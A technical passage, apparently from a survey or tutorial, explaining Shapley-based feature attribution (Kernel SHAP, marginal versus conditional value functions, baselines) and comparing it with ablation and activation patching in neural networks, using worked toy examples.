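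The scores also depend on which model output is explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explain the same models' probability, log-odds (the logit) and final yes-or-no decision. The three explanations can differ in the sign of a feature's score and in which feature matters most.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different kernel. It keeps the linear surrogate and the weighted squared loss, drops the complexity penalty Ω, and weights each altered copy by

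π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

S is the set of features present in the copy, and C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the coefficients of the best linear fit are the Shapley values.

The sickness score shows how this works. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in both cases. That fixes the intercept at 0 and makes the two coefficients add up to 2. If the coefficient of fever is a, the coefficient of cough is 2 − a. The two remaining cases each have a weight of ½, and their total error is

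½(5 − a)² + ½(5 − (2 − a))²

This is smallest when a = 1, the Shapley value.

With more players, we can compare any two of them, i and k. In the regression, φᵢ − φₖ is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {k}) over all sets T that contain neither player, with weights proportional to the kernel for sets of size |T| + 1. For Shapley values, φᵢ − φₖ is an average of the same differences with weights of |T|! (M − |T| − 2)! / (M − 1)!. The two averages agree if the kernel for a set of size s is proportional to (s − 1)! (M − s − 1)!. Writing out C(M, s) shows that Lundberg and Lee's kernel has this form. Since the differences between players match and the totals do too, every coefficient equals the corresponding Shapley value.

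The Shapley kernel has no width for the user to choose, and its weights have little to do with closeness to the original input. A copy with one feature present gets the same weight as a copy with one feature missing. With 15 features, either gets 1,716 times the weight of a copy with seven features present. LIME's kernel instead gives the least weight to copies with almost no features present. Kernel SHAP is local in the sense that it explains a single prediction, but it doesn't approximate the model near that input.

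### The cost of an exact answer

Computing exact Shapley values generally requires the model's output for all 2ᴹ subsets of the M features, which is too many for most inputs. The simplest alternative is permutation sampling, which adds the features one at a time in random order, repeats this for several orders, and averages the change in output from adding each feature. The changes in each order add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so the estimates do too, even with a small sample.

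Kernel SHAP draws random sets of features and solves the regression for those. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer model runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy. Nobody had proved that its estimates are right on average, so Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, built a provably unbiased version to compare it with. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset. The original had almost no bias and varied much less between runs, so they recommend it. They also suggest pairing each set with its complement, the set of all the other features. According to Rozemberczki and colleagues, this speeds up convergence about tenfold.

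Other versions of SHAP save time by using the structure of a particular kind of model.

**Linear SHAP.** In a linear model with independent features, adding a feature always has the same effect, whatever the order. Replacing the feature's average value with its actual value x changes the output by

φ = w(x − E[x])

where w is the feature's coefficient and E[x] is its average. Suppose that each late payment adds 3 points to a loan applicant's risk score and that the average applicant has 0.9 late payments. An applicant with one late payment gets a SHAP score of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for that feature, and an applicant with none gets −2.7. A feature at its average gets zero, however large its coefficient.

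For decision trees and their ensembles, Tree SHAP follows the branches instead of running the model on every set of features. When a split uses an absent feature, one version follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Another fills in absent features with values from a dataset. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses this second kind of value function, which can give different scores from the first for the same tree.

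**Deep SHAP** adapts DeepLIFT's method of working backwards through a neural network's layers. At each step, it divides an input's Shapley share by the input's difference from its baseline to get a multiplier, the average change in output per unit of change in the input. It multiplies the multipliers along each path from a feature to the output and adds the products, as the chain rule does with derivatives. A feature's score is this sum times the feature's difference from its baseline.

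In the toy classifier, the multipliers from the approval and negation neurons to the logit are 2 and −3. For the review "not good", the approval neuron rises from 0 to 1 as "good" goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The sum inside the negation neuron rises from −1 to 1, but its activation rises only from 0 to 1, so the multiplier for each word is ½. The score is 2 × 1 − 3 × ½ = 0.5 for "good" and −3 × ½ = −1.5 for "not". A single backward pass gives both scores, which are the exact Shapley values.

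Deep SHAP isn't always exact, because it applies the Shapley formula to each step separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a network that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, with baselines of 0. By symmetry, the correct scores are ⅓ each. If the network multiplies the first two features and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½. If it starts with the last two, the scores are ½, ¼ and ¼. The scores therefore depend on the order of the multiplications, even though the output is the same for every input.

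### Tokens and sentences as players

In a language model, SHAP can explain the probability of a particular next token. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens. The model's most likely reply begins with "No", which has a probability of about 36%. To score the eight tokens, SHAP deletes or replaces some of them and records the new log probability of "No". According to the post, this takes at least a couple of hundred runs of the model.

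That explains only one token of the reply. For a reply of six tokens, the procedure runs six times, each time keeping the earlier part of the reply fixed, and produces 8 × 6 = 48 scores. Treating whole names, sentences or paragraphs as players reduces the number of scores. Log probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, and SHAP can then detect only whether the most likely token changes.

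To explain a long answer as a whole, the user has to turn it into a single number, such as its similarity to the original answer. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. The problem is smaller when the model's task is to make a prediction. *Shapley in Context* (2026) explains predictions from financial text and argues that the scores respect basic principles from finance, though it lists the amount of computation required as a limitation.

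A further difficulty is that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out that the Shapley guarantees assume a deterministic model, and examine which ones still hold in different implementations. If a program runs the model again every time it needs v(S), the gains may no longer add up to the total. Storing one answer for each set solves this, since the stored values form an ordinary game, but another run could store different answers and produce different scores.

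Some methods with similar names use a different game. TokenSHAP, by Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), estimates token scores by random sampling. TokenShapley (2025) uses the model's last-layer activations to measure how similar each generated token is to the tokens in the prompt, and calculates Shapley values from those similarities. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a version that scores a passage by adding up its tokens' positive values. This discards the negative values, so the passage scores may not add up to the original total. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) scores the skills of an AI agent instead of parts of a text.

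### How much SHAP and LIME disagree

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's scores could differ substantially from SHAP's even for a decision tree with ten features. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared the two methods while auditing a model that predicts loan defaults. They trained the model on a public dataset of 32,581 applications, using 17 input columns. They ran SHAP on 100 applications and LIME on 50, and ranked the features by overall importance under each method.

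| Comparison of the rankings | Result |
|---|---|
| Features in both top tens | 8 |
| Features in both top threes | 1 |
| Rank correlation of the 8 shared features (Kendall's τ) | 0.43 (p = 0.18) |
| SHAP's rank for LIME's top feature | 11th |
| LIME's rank for SHAP's top feature | 3rd |

SHAP's top feature was the size of the loan relative to income, while LIME's was whether the applicant owned their home. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, about two more than two random lists of ten from the 17 columns would share on average. The correlation of 0.43 between their rankings of those eight features is compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong one. Some of the disagreement may have come from the different numbers of applications or from LIME's sampling noise.

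LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they weight altered inputs differently and can also replace absent features differently. But disagreement makes a combined ranking hard to interpret. Pratama and Tseng's system averaged the two sets of scores and passed the top four features to a language model, which wrote an explanation for the loan officer. They conclude that averaging two rankings with different orders doesn't produce a consensus, and suggest combining only the lists of important features.

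## What it means for an input to be absent

Most models can't run with an input missing. A network trained on tables with ten columns needs ten numbers, so LIME and SHAP have to put something in place of every feature they remove. Deleting a word was a natural choice for the toy classifier, but a patient's height or a patch of a photograph has no obvious empty value. There are three main options:

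| Replacement | What an absent feature becomes | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline | a value chosen in advance, such as zero or the feature's average | v(S) = f(x_S, b) |
| marginal | a draw from the data, regardless of the features that are present | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X)] |
| conditional | a draw from the data that is consistent with the features that are present | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X) given X_S = x_S] |

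x_S stands for the values of the features in S, b for the baseline values of the absent features, and X for randomly drawn values of those absent features. E is the average over many draws. Suppose a medical model receives a patient's age, which is six, but height is absent. A fixed baseline might set the child's height to the average for all patients. Marginal replacement uses the heights of randomly chosen patients, most of them adults. Conditional replacement uses the heights of other six-year-olds.

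*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says this choice often has the largest consequences in Shapley-based methods. Marginal and conditional values are certain to agree only when the features are independent, as fever and cough were in the sickness example. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, but used marginal replacement as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Researchers still disagree about which of the two should define SHAP and which is the approximation.

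### A duplicated input

The disagreement is easiest to see in a model that ignores one of its two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In the data, x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so both average 0. The input to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.

| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
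| **SHAP scores for x₁ and x₂** | **1 and 0** | **½ and ½** |

The two columns differ only when x₂ is present alone. Marginal replacement then draws x₁ at random, and the output averages 0. Conditional replacement uses only rows where x₂ = 1, and x₁ = 1 in all of them. Whichever feature is added first therefore raises the conditional value from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature gets half the credit as a result.

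A fixed baseline of 0 gives the same scores as marginal replacement. With a baseline of −1 for both features, the scores are 2 and 0. With a baseline of 1 for both, the scores are both 0 because the input equals the baseline.

This example is adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). In the original, the features are 0 or 1 and average ½, so the scores add up to only ½. The marginal scores are ½ and 0, and the conditional scores are ¼ each.

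The same thing happens to a lesser degree when two features are merely correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, whose features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If all three features equal 1 and are independent, both versions of SHAP give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the marginal scores stay the same, but the conditional scores of x₂ and x₃ become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. With a correlation of 0.5, they are 2.25 and 2.75. As the correlation approaches 1, both approach 2.5.

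### Should an input the model never reads get credit?

In the duplicated-input example, conditional SHAP gives half the credit to x₂, which has no effect on the model's output. This is consistent with the null-player axiom because the axiom applies to the value function, whose value changes when x₂ is added to the empty set. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a stronger requirement, called Dummy, under which a feature that never affects the model's output must get a score of zero. Marginal SHAP meets this requirement, unlike conditional SHAP.

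Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values with a causal argument:

1. An explanation of a model should describe how the model's inputs affect its output. The causal relations between the real things behind those inputs don't matter. A disease may cause a symptom, but inside the program the symptom is an input and the diagnosis is an output.
2. To find the effect of one input, we set it to a chosen value and leave the others alone.
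3. Setting an input by hand provides no information about the others, so they should keep their usual distribution. The average output is then exactly the marginal value.

They conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right, and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution makes it worse. In their experiments with linear models, marginal SHAP had smaller errors than conditional SHAP. But they defined the correct score by the Linear SHAP formula, which gives the marginal scores of any linear model. The experiments therefore show how far conditional scores can differ from that formula, but not that the formula is the right standard.

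The case for conditional values rests instead on treating an absent feature as one whose value we don't know, like the unknown symptoms in the sickness example. The sensible prediction is then the model's average output over the values the feature could have, given what we do know. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues prove that only conditional replacement keeps the model's predictions on partial inputs consistent with the distribution of the data.

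Covert and colleagues also show that this approach matches what would happen if we trained a separate, optimal model for every set of features. A model trained only on x₂ would predict just as well as one trained only on x₁, so on this view x₂ deserves half the credit. They acknowledge the drawback that features the model doesn't use can appear important, and suggest other ways to replace missing features for users who want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

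Conditional SHAP follows the principle that an explanation should depend only on how a model behaves on realistic inputs, while marginal SHAP follows the principle that an input the model doesn't use should get a score of zero. Both principles are attractive, but no method can satisfy both. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data, so that the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ always give identical outputs on it. The first principle then requires f and g to have the same scores, and conditional SHAP gives ½ to each input in both models. The second requires x₁ and x₂ to get 1 and 0 in f but 0 and 1 in g, as they do under marginal SHAP.

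The choice between conditional and marginal SHAP matters in an audit for discrimination. Suppose a lender's model reads applicants' postcodes, which are correlated with ethnicity, but doesn't read ethnicity itself. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a nonzero conditional score for a protected feature could lead an auditor to conclude that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues see the same score as a way to detect indirect dependence, although they note that ordinary correlation analysis can do this too. The score shows that ethnicity carries information about the model's output, not that the model reads ethnicity. A score of zero from marginal SHAP doesn't rule out indirect discrimination.

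Conditional scores also depend on which features the explanation includes beyond those the model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important.

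A conditional score can move in the wrong direction even for a feature that the model reads. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is 100x + y, and the data consist of three equally common rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score of y is 16.1 for the row (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1), although raising y from 0 to 1 increases the model's output. The score falls because y = 1 makes it more likely that x is 0, which lowers the expected output.

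### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the use. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit people who want to know how a model makes its predictions, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit people who use a model to learn about the world. They tested one example of each use.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, then set up to ten of them to their averages, starting with the highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score measures the effect of moving a feature to its average while the others stay fixed. When a real applicant's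 income rises, several other features may change too, and the test doesn't account for this.

The second case used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding some noise. They trained a Lasso model to predict the response. Lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so it can miss the gene that matters. Conditional SHAP divides the credit among the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

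Marginal SHAP can also achieve this when the model is Elastic Net, another kind of linear regression, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Marginal SHAP recovered more of the true genes from an Elastic Net model than from a Lasso model. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours. People who want to learn about the world may find it easier to choose a better model than a different value function.

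### Unrealistic inputs

Marginal replacement runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. It creates rows in which x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1 in the duplicated-input example, and records of six-year-olds who are 180 cm tall in the medical example. A fixed baseline causes the same problem. If the baseline for an image is black, the model receives a photograph with black patches.

Training provides little control over a model's behaviour on such inputs. Consider

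h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

The second term is zero whenever x₁ = x₂, so h has the same output as f = x₁ on every row of the data. But its marginal SHAP scores for the input (1, 1) are 11 and −10. These scores are accurate for h, which responds strongly when x₁ and x₂ differ, but that response never affects a prediction on real data. Conditional SHAP gives ½ and ½, as it did for f. Someone can also build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide what it relies on.

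Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs only if the conditional distribution is known, which it usually isn't. The simplest estimate uses the rows of data that match the input on the features that are present. When the features are continuous, the input itself may be the only matching row. In that case, any one feature is enough to identify the row, so the first feature added receives the entire attribution. Each feature is added first equally often across the possible orderings, so all features end up with the same score.

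Sundararajan and Najmi observed this on data from 442 people with diabetes. Their linear model used only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Treating rows with similar values as matches reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on how similar the rows had to be.

Better estimates need a model of the data. Researchers have used normal distributions and generative models, and have trained substitute models to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained for tabular data. An error in any of these estimates carries over into the explanation, so a strange conditional score may come from the model, the data or the estimate.

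*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) changes the value function itself to include the probability of the altered input as well as the model's output. A feature is then guaranteed a score of zero only if neither the model nor the probability of the data depends on it. The scores add up to a difference in the product of the model's output and this probability, which is harder to interpret than a difference in output alone.

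*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) lets a change in one feature carry over to the features it causes. In the duplicated-input example, x₁ and x₂ score 1 and 0 if x₁ causes x₂, because changing x₂ doesn't change x₁, and ½ each if x₂ causes x₁. The method gives a principled way to decide when an unread input deserves credit, but it requires knowing which features cause which, which many users don't know.

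### LIME and SHAP side by side

The rule for replacing absent inputs is separate from the rule that turns the model's outputs into scores. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results.

| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | How it summarises |
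|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for images | fixed replacement colour | prediction | weighted linear fit |
| LIME for tables | random value from outside the feature's current range | prediction | weighted linear fit |
| SHAP as originally defined | conditional replacement | prediction | Shapley value |
| Kernel SHAP | marginal replacement | prediction | Shapley value |
| Tree SHAP (version without a background dataset) | weighted average of both branches | prediction | Shapley value |

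All five measure the prediction, but the same framework can explain the model's error or the activation of a hidden layer. The choices can also be recombined, for example by using LIME's linear fit with conditional replacement, or Shapley values with LIME's replacement colours. On tabular data, standard LIME and Kernel SHAP differ in both the removal rule and the summary, so comparing them doesn't show which difference is responsible for a disagreement.

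LIME's rule for tables is unusual because the replacement depends on the value it replaces. When LIME removes x₁ = 1 in the duplicated-input example, the only other value is −1, so the output drops from 1 to −1. Without a penalty on the coefficients, LIME gives x₁ a weight of 2, twice its marginal SHAP score, and x₂ a weight of 0. Covert and colleagues argue that this rule doesn't fully remove a feature, because the values LIME excludes still reveal something about the original.

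### Choosing and testing a baseline

The table has three kinds of SHAP, and Sundararajan and Najmi list more methods that use the name "Shapley value". Some retrain the model for every set of features. Others draw the value of each absent feature separately instead of taking all the values from the same row, which can change the scores. Suppose a model multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Its average output is ½ if both values come from the same row, but ¼ if they are drawn separately. The scores for the input (1, 1) therefore add up to ½ in the first case and ¾ in the second.

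Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline partly because it lets the user choose the comparison. For example, an applicant refused a loan may want to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of zero and the other features get all the credit. When no single baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the scores over baselines drawn from the data, which gives the marginal values. *Shapley in Context* also uses a fixed baseline, a neutral text, because it preserves the axioms for financial language.

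A baseline can be unsuitable for physical reasons. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Zero is a reasonable baseline for a temperature field that averages about zero, but not for density or permeability, which can't be zero in these equations, so *OperatorSHAP* recommends using the mean for them. In its tests on two equations, switching between zero and the mean made little difference to how faithful the explanations appeared. But the tests compared each baseline's explanations with a separate reference, so similar results don't mean that the explanations agreed. *OperatorSHAP* warns that explanations from different baselines may not even be correlated, and advises users to report the baseline with every explanation.

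*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, compared eight ways of representing absent features, including zero and mean baselines, marginal replacement and conditional replacement. It used the same kind of estimator for all eight, so that differences in the algorithms wouldn't obscure the effect of how absence was defined. None of the eight was best on every automatic measure. The zero baseline did best on a test that removes the highest-scoring features and checks how quickly the model becomes uncertain. But that test also has to replace the removed features with something, so it can't establish which replacement is right.

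They also asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases with or without explanations, and collected 3,735 reviews. None of the eight versions made the reviewers more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Reviewers' confidence in an explanation is therefore no evidence that its baseline was a good choice. The automatic measures also poorly predicted which explanations people found clear. The eight versions may still differ in correctness, because an accurate description of a model may not help someone spot fraud.

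## How attribution differs from causal intervention

An intervention inside a network overrides some part of the running model and measures the change in its output. LIME and SHAP also change something and run the model again, so it is too simple to call SHAP correlational and interventions causal, as people often do.

### Ablation

An ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, and then runs the rest of the network as usual. The three common kinds differ in the replacement:

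- zero ablation uses 0
- mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset
- resample ablation uses the component's activation on some other input

For the review "not good", the toy classifier's negation neuron has an activation of 1 and the logit is −1. Zero ablation raises the logit to 2. If the four possible reviews are equally common, the neuron's average activation is 0.25, so mean ablation gives a logit of 2 − 3 × 0.25 = 1.25. Resample ablation gives 2 when the replacement activation comes from any of three reviews and −1 when it comes from the fourth, for an average of 1.25. The two results agree only because the last step of this network is linear.

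Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. But the mean can be a value that the component never takes. The negation neuron's mean activation is 0.25, for example, and no review produces that value. Resample ablation only uses values that the component really takes, an advantage that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods for studying the inside of language models.

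Resampling can still produce unrealistic combinations of values. Suppose we keep the review "not good" but give the approval neuron its activation from the review "not", which is 0. The negation neuron is then active without the approval neuron, which never happens in a real review. Marginal replacement has the same problem with input features.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component might disrupt the model's handling of English, of landmarks or of factual statements. Copying the component's activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying it from a run on "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language instead.

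The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure the change in the output, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
4. Repeat this for every component of interest.

The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt does not. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies an activation in the opposite direction to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers according to human preferences, uses the preferred and rejected answers as the pair. It offers zero ablation when no such pair exists, with a warning that setting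 activations to zero puts the model in an abnormal state.

The corrupted prompt has the same role as a baseline in SHAP. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but misses components that make the model answer with a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country. Similarly, a loan applicant's age gets a SHAP score of zero if the baseline has the same age. Sarpong and Commey call an attribution without a stated value function and baseline "an underdetermined quantity", and the same is true of a patching effect without a stated pair of prompts.

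Patching results also depend on how the output is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead, because the model usually strongly prefers the wrong answer on the corrupted prompt. A patch that merely damages the model lowers that answer's logit, which looks like a partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

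### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis asks how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component, called the mediator. In the toy classifier, adding "good" to the review "not" changes the logit from 0 to −1. With the negation neuron as the mediator, there are three effects to measure:

| Effect | Review | Activation of the negation neuron | Change in the logit |
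|---|---|---|---|
| total | changes to "not good" | changes from 0 to 1 | −1 |
| indirect | stays "not" | set to 1, as for "not good" | −3 |
| direct | changes to "not good" | held at 0, as for "not" | +2 |

The word "good" lowers the logit by 3 through the negation neuron and raises it by 2 through the approval neuron. The total effect of −1 doesn't show these separate effects. Activation patching measures indirect effects, since it replaces one component's activation with the one it has on another input and leaves the current input unchanged.

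An indirect effect can still combine several routes, because a patched component influences everything that comes after it. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen later component. Unlike ordinary patching, it can therefore show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens A's effect.

### SHAP also intervenes on the model

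LIME and marginal SHAP set some input features to chosen values and rerun the model, so every entry in their value functions comes from an intervention on the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls the marginal value function "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". Conditional SHAP also reruns the model, but its scores mix the model's behaviour with correlations in the data, as in the duplicated-input example. "Correlational" therefore describes conditional SHAP, but not LIME or marginal SHAP.

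None of these methods identifies causes in the world. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) treats the trained model as the causal model, with the features as possible causes and the prediction as their effect. If a cough raises a patient's predicted risk, it doesn't follow that suppressing the cough would make the patient healthier. Similarly, patching can show that a neuron affects the network's output on the prompts tested, but not that the network's reasoning matches how the world works.

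Three differences remain:

| | LIME and marginal SHAP | Ablation and patching |
|---|---|---|
| Where the change is made | input features | components inside the network |
| How many parts change at once | many different combinations | usually one, or everything outside a chosen group |
| What the result averages over | combinations of present features | often prompts, but not combinations |

The first difference isn't fundamental, because the players in a Shapley calculation can be neurons. Because of the other two, attribution and intervention can give different results even for the same neurons.

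### When either unit is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose two hidden units in the same layer are both active on the clean input, where the output is 1, and both inactive on the corrupted input, where the output is 0. In one network, either unit alone is enough for an output of 1, while in another, both must be active.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither unit | 0 | 0 |
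| Output with one unit | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both units | 1 | 1 |
| **Loss from removing one unit (noising)** | **0** | **1** |
| **Gain from restoring one unit alone (denoising)** | **1** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of each unit** | **½** | **½** |

Removing a unit measures its contribution when the other unit is present, and restoring it alone measures its contribution when the other is absent. With two units, the Shapley value is the average of these measurements, which is ½ in both networks.

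Removing one unit at a time suggests that neither unit matters in the first network, where either is enough, and restoring one at a time suggests the same in the second, where both are needed. Shapley values detect the units in both networks but don't distinguish the networks. Reporting the loss from removing a unit separately from the gain from restoring it does distinguish them, as does the interaction between the units. The interaction is the output with both units, minus the outputs with each unit alone, plus the output with neither. It is −1 in the first network and +1 in the second.

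The problem gets worse with more units. If any one of ten units is enough to produce an output of 1, removing a single unit changes nothing, and each unit has a Shapley value of 0.1. If all ten are needed, removing any one of them lowers the output by 1, but each Shapley value is still 0.1.

Direct and indirect effects also may not add up to the total effect. Suppose the input changes from corrupted to clean and one of the two units is the mediator. The total effect is 1 in both networks. When either unit is enough to produce the output, the indirect and direct effects are both 1, so they add up to 2. When both units are needed, they are both 0.

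Language models contain redundant components. In a standard test called indirect object identification, a model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Attention heads are components that move information from one token to another, and certain heads in GPT-2 copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate one of these heads, backup heads start doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so an ablation would show only about 30% of the original head's contribution. Redundancy may also explain why Wong and colleagues' sentiment classifier lost so little accuracy without its five most heavily weighted units.

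Denoising no longer measures the same thing as adding a player to an empty set when the components are in different layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore the answer, because that activation already includes the head's contribution.

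In a Shapley calculation, a neuron that is present normally recomputes its activation from its inputs. If the head is absent, the neuron doesn't receive "Nobel" and stays inactive, so adding the neuron doesn't change the value. A value function for components therefore has to define both "present" and "absent".

### Predicting the effect of a change

Many people read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. A model with a single feature x shows why this can fail. Compare

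f(x) = x

with

g(x) = 4x for x up to ½, and 3 − 2x for larger x

Models f and g both output 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at an input of x = 1. The SHAP score for x has to account for the whole difference, so it is 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises the output of f and lowers the output of g.

The same construction works with more features. We can add to any model a term that depends on only one feature and is zero at both the baseline and the input. The term's SHAP scores are all zero, so by linearity adding it leaves the model's scores unchanged. But it can make the output rise or fall as steeply as we like near the input.

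*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) makes this a general result. It assumes that the scores satisfy linearity and efficiency (also called completeness), as SHAP and integrated gradients scores do, and that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

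Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the input, whether it relies on a spurious feature, or what someone should change to get a different decision. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

The theorem proves that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. For a linear model, dividing a feature's marginal SHAP score by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the feature's exact effect per unit, as long as that difference isn't zero. A trained network may also be much smoother than the functions in the proof. But the scores alone aren't enough to tell which kind of model produced them.

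Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with every function in some class that makes the same prediction for the input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input.

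Günther and colleagues go too far in arguing that local explanations are meaningless without such assurances. An explanation can correctly describe the model at one input, and rule out some alternative models, without making the set of remaining models less complex. Their results also apply to counterfactual explanations, which give a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. These explanations are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, although each one is a correct prediction about an intervention. They become informative when there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

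*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs, although *Sum-of-Parts* says they offer no clear alternative. They report that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would reverse a refusal doesn't need a score for income, because the lender can run the model with the higher figure.

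### Important features that are neither necessary nor sufficient

A feature is necessary for a prediction if changing it alone changes the prediction. It is sufficient if keeping it fixed guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes earlier work that interprets each term of the Shapley sum as the sufficiency of a feature relative to one set of other features. But these terms can cancel when added.

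Consider a model of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ is both sufficient and necessary for the output of 1. Keeping it at 1 guarantees that output, and changing it to 0 changes the output to 0. Changing only x₂ has no effect. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for x₁ and −½ for x₂.

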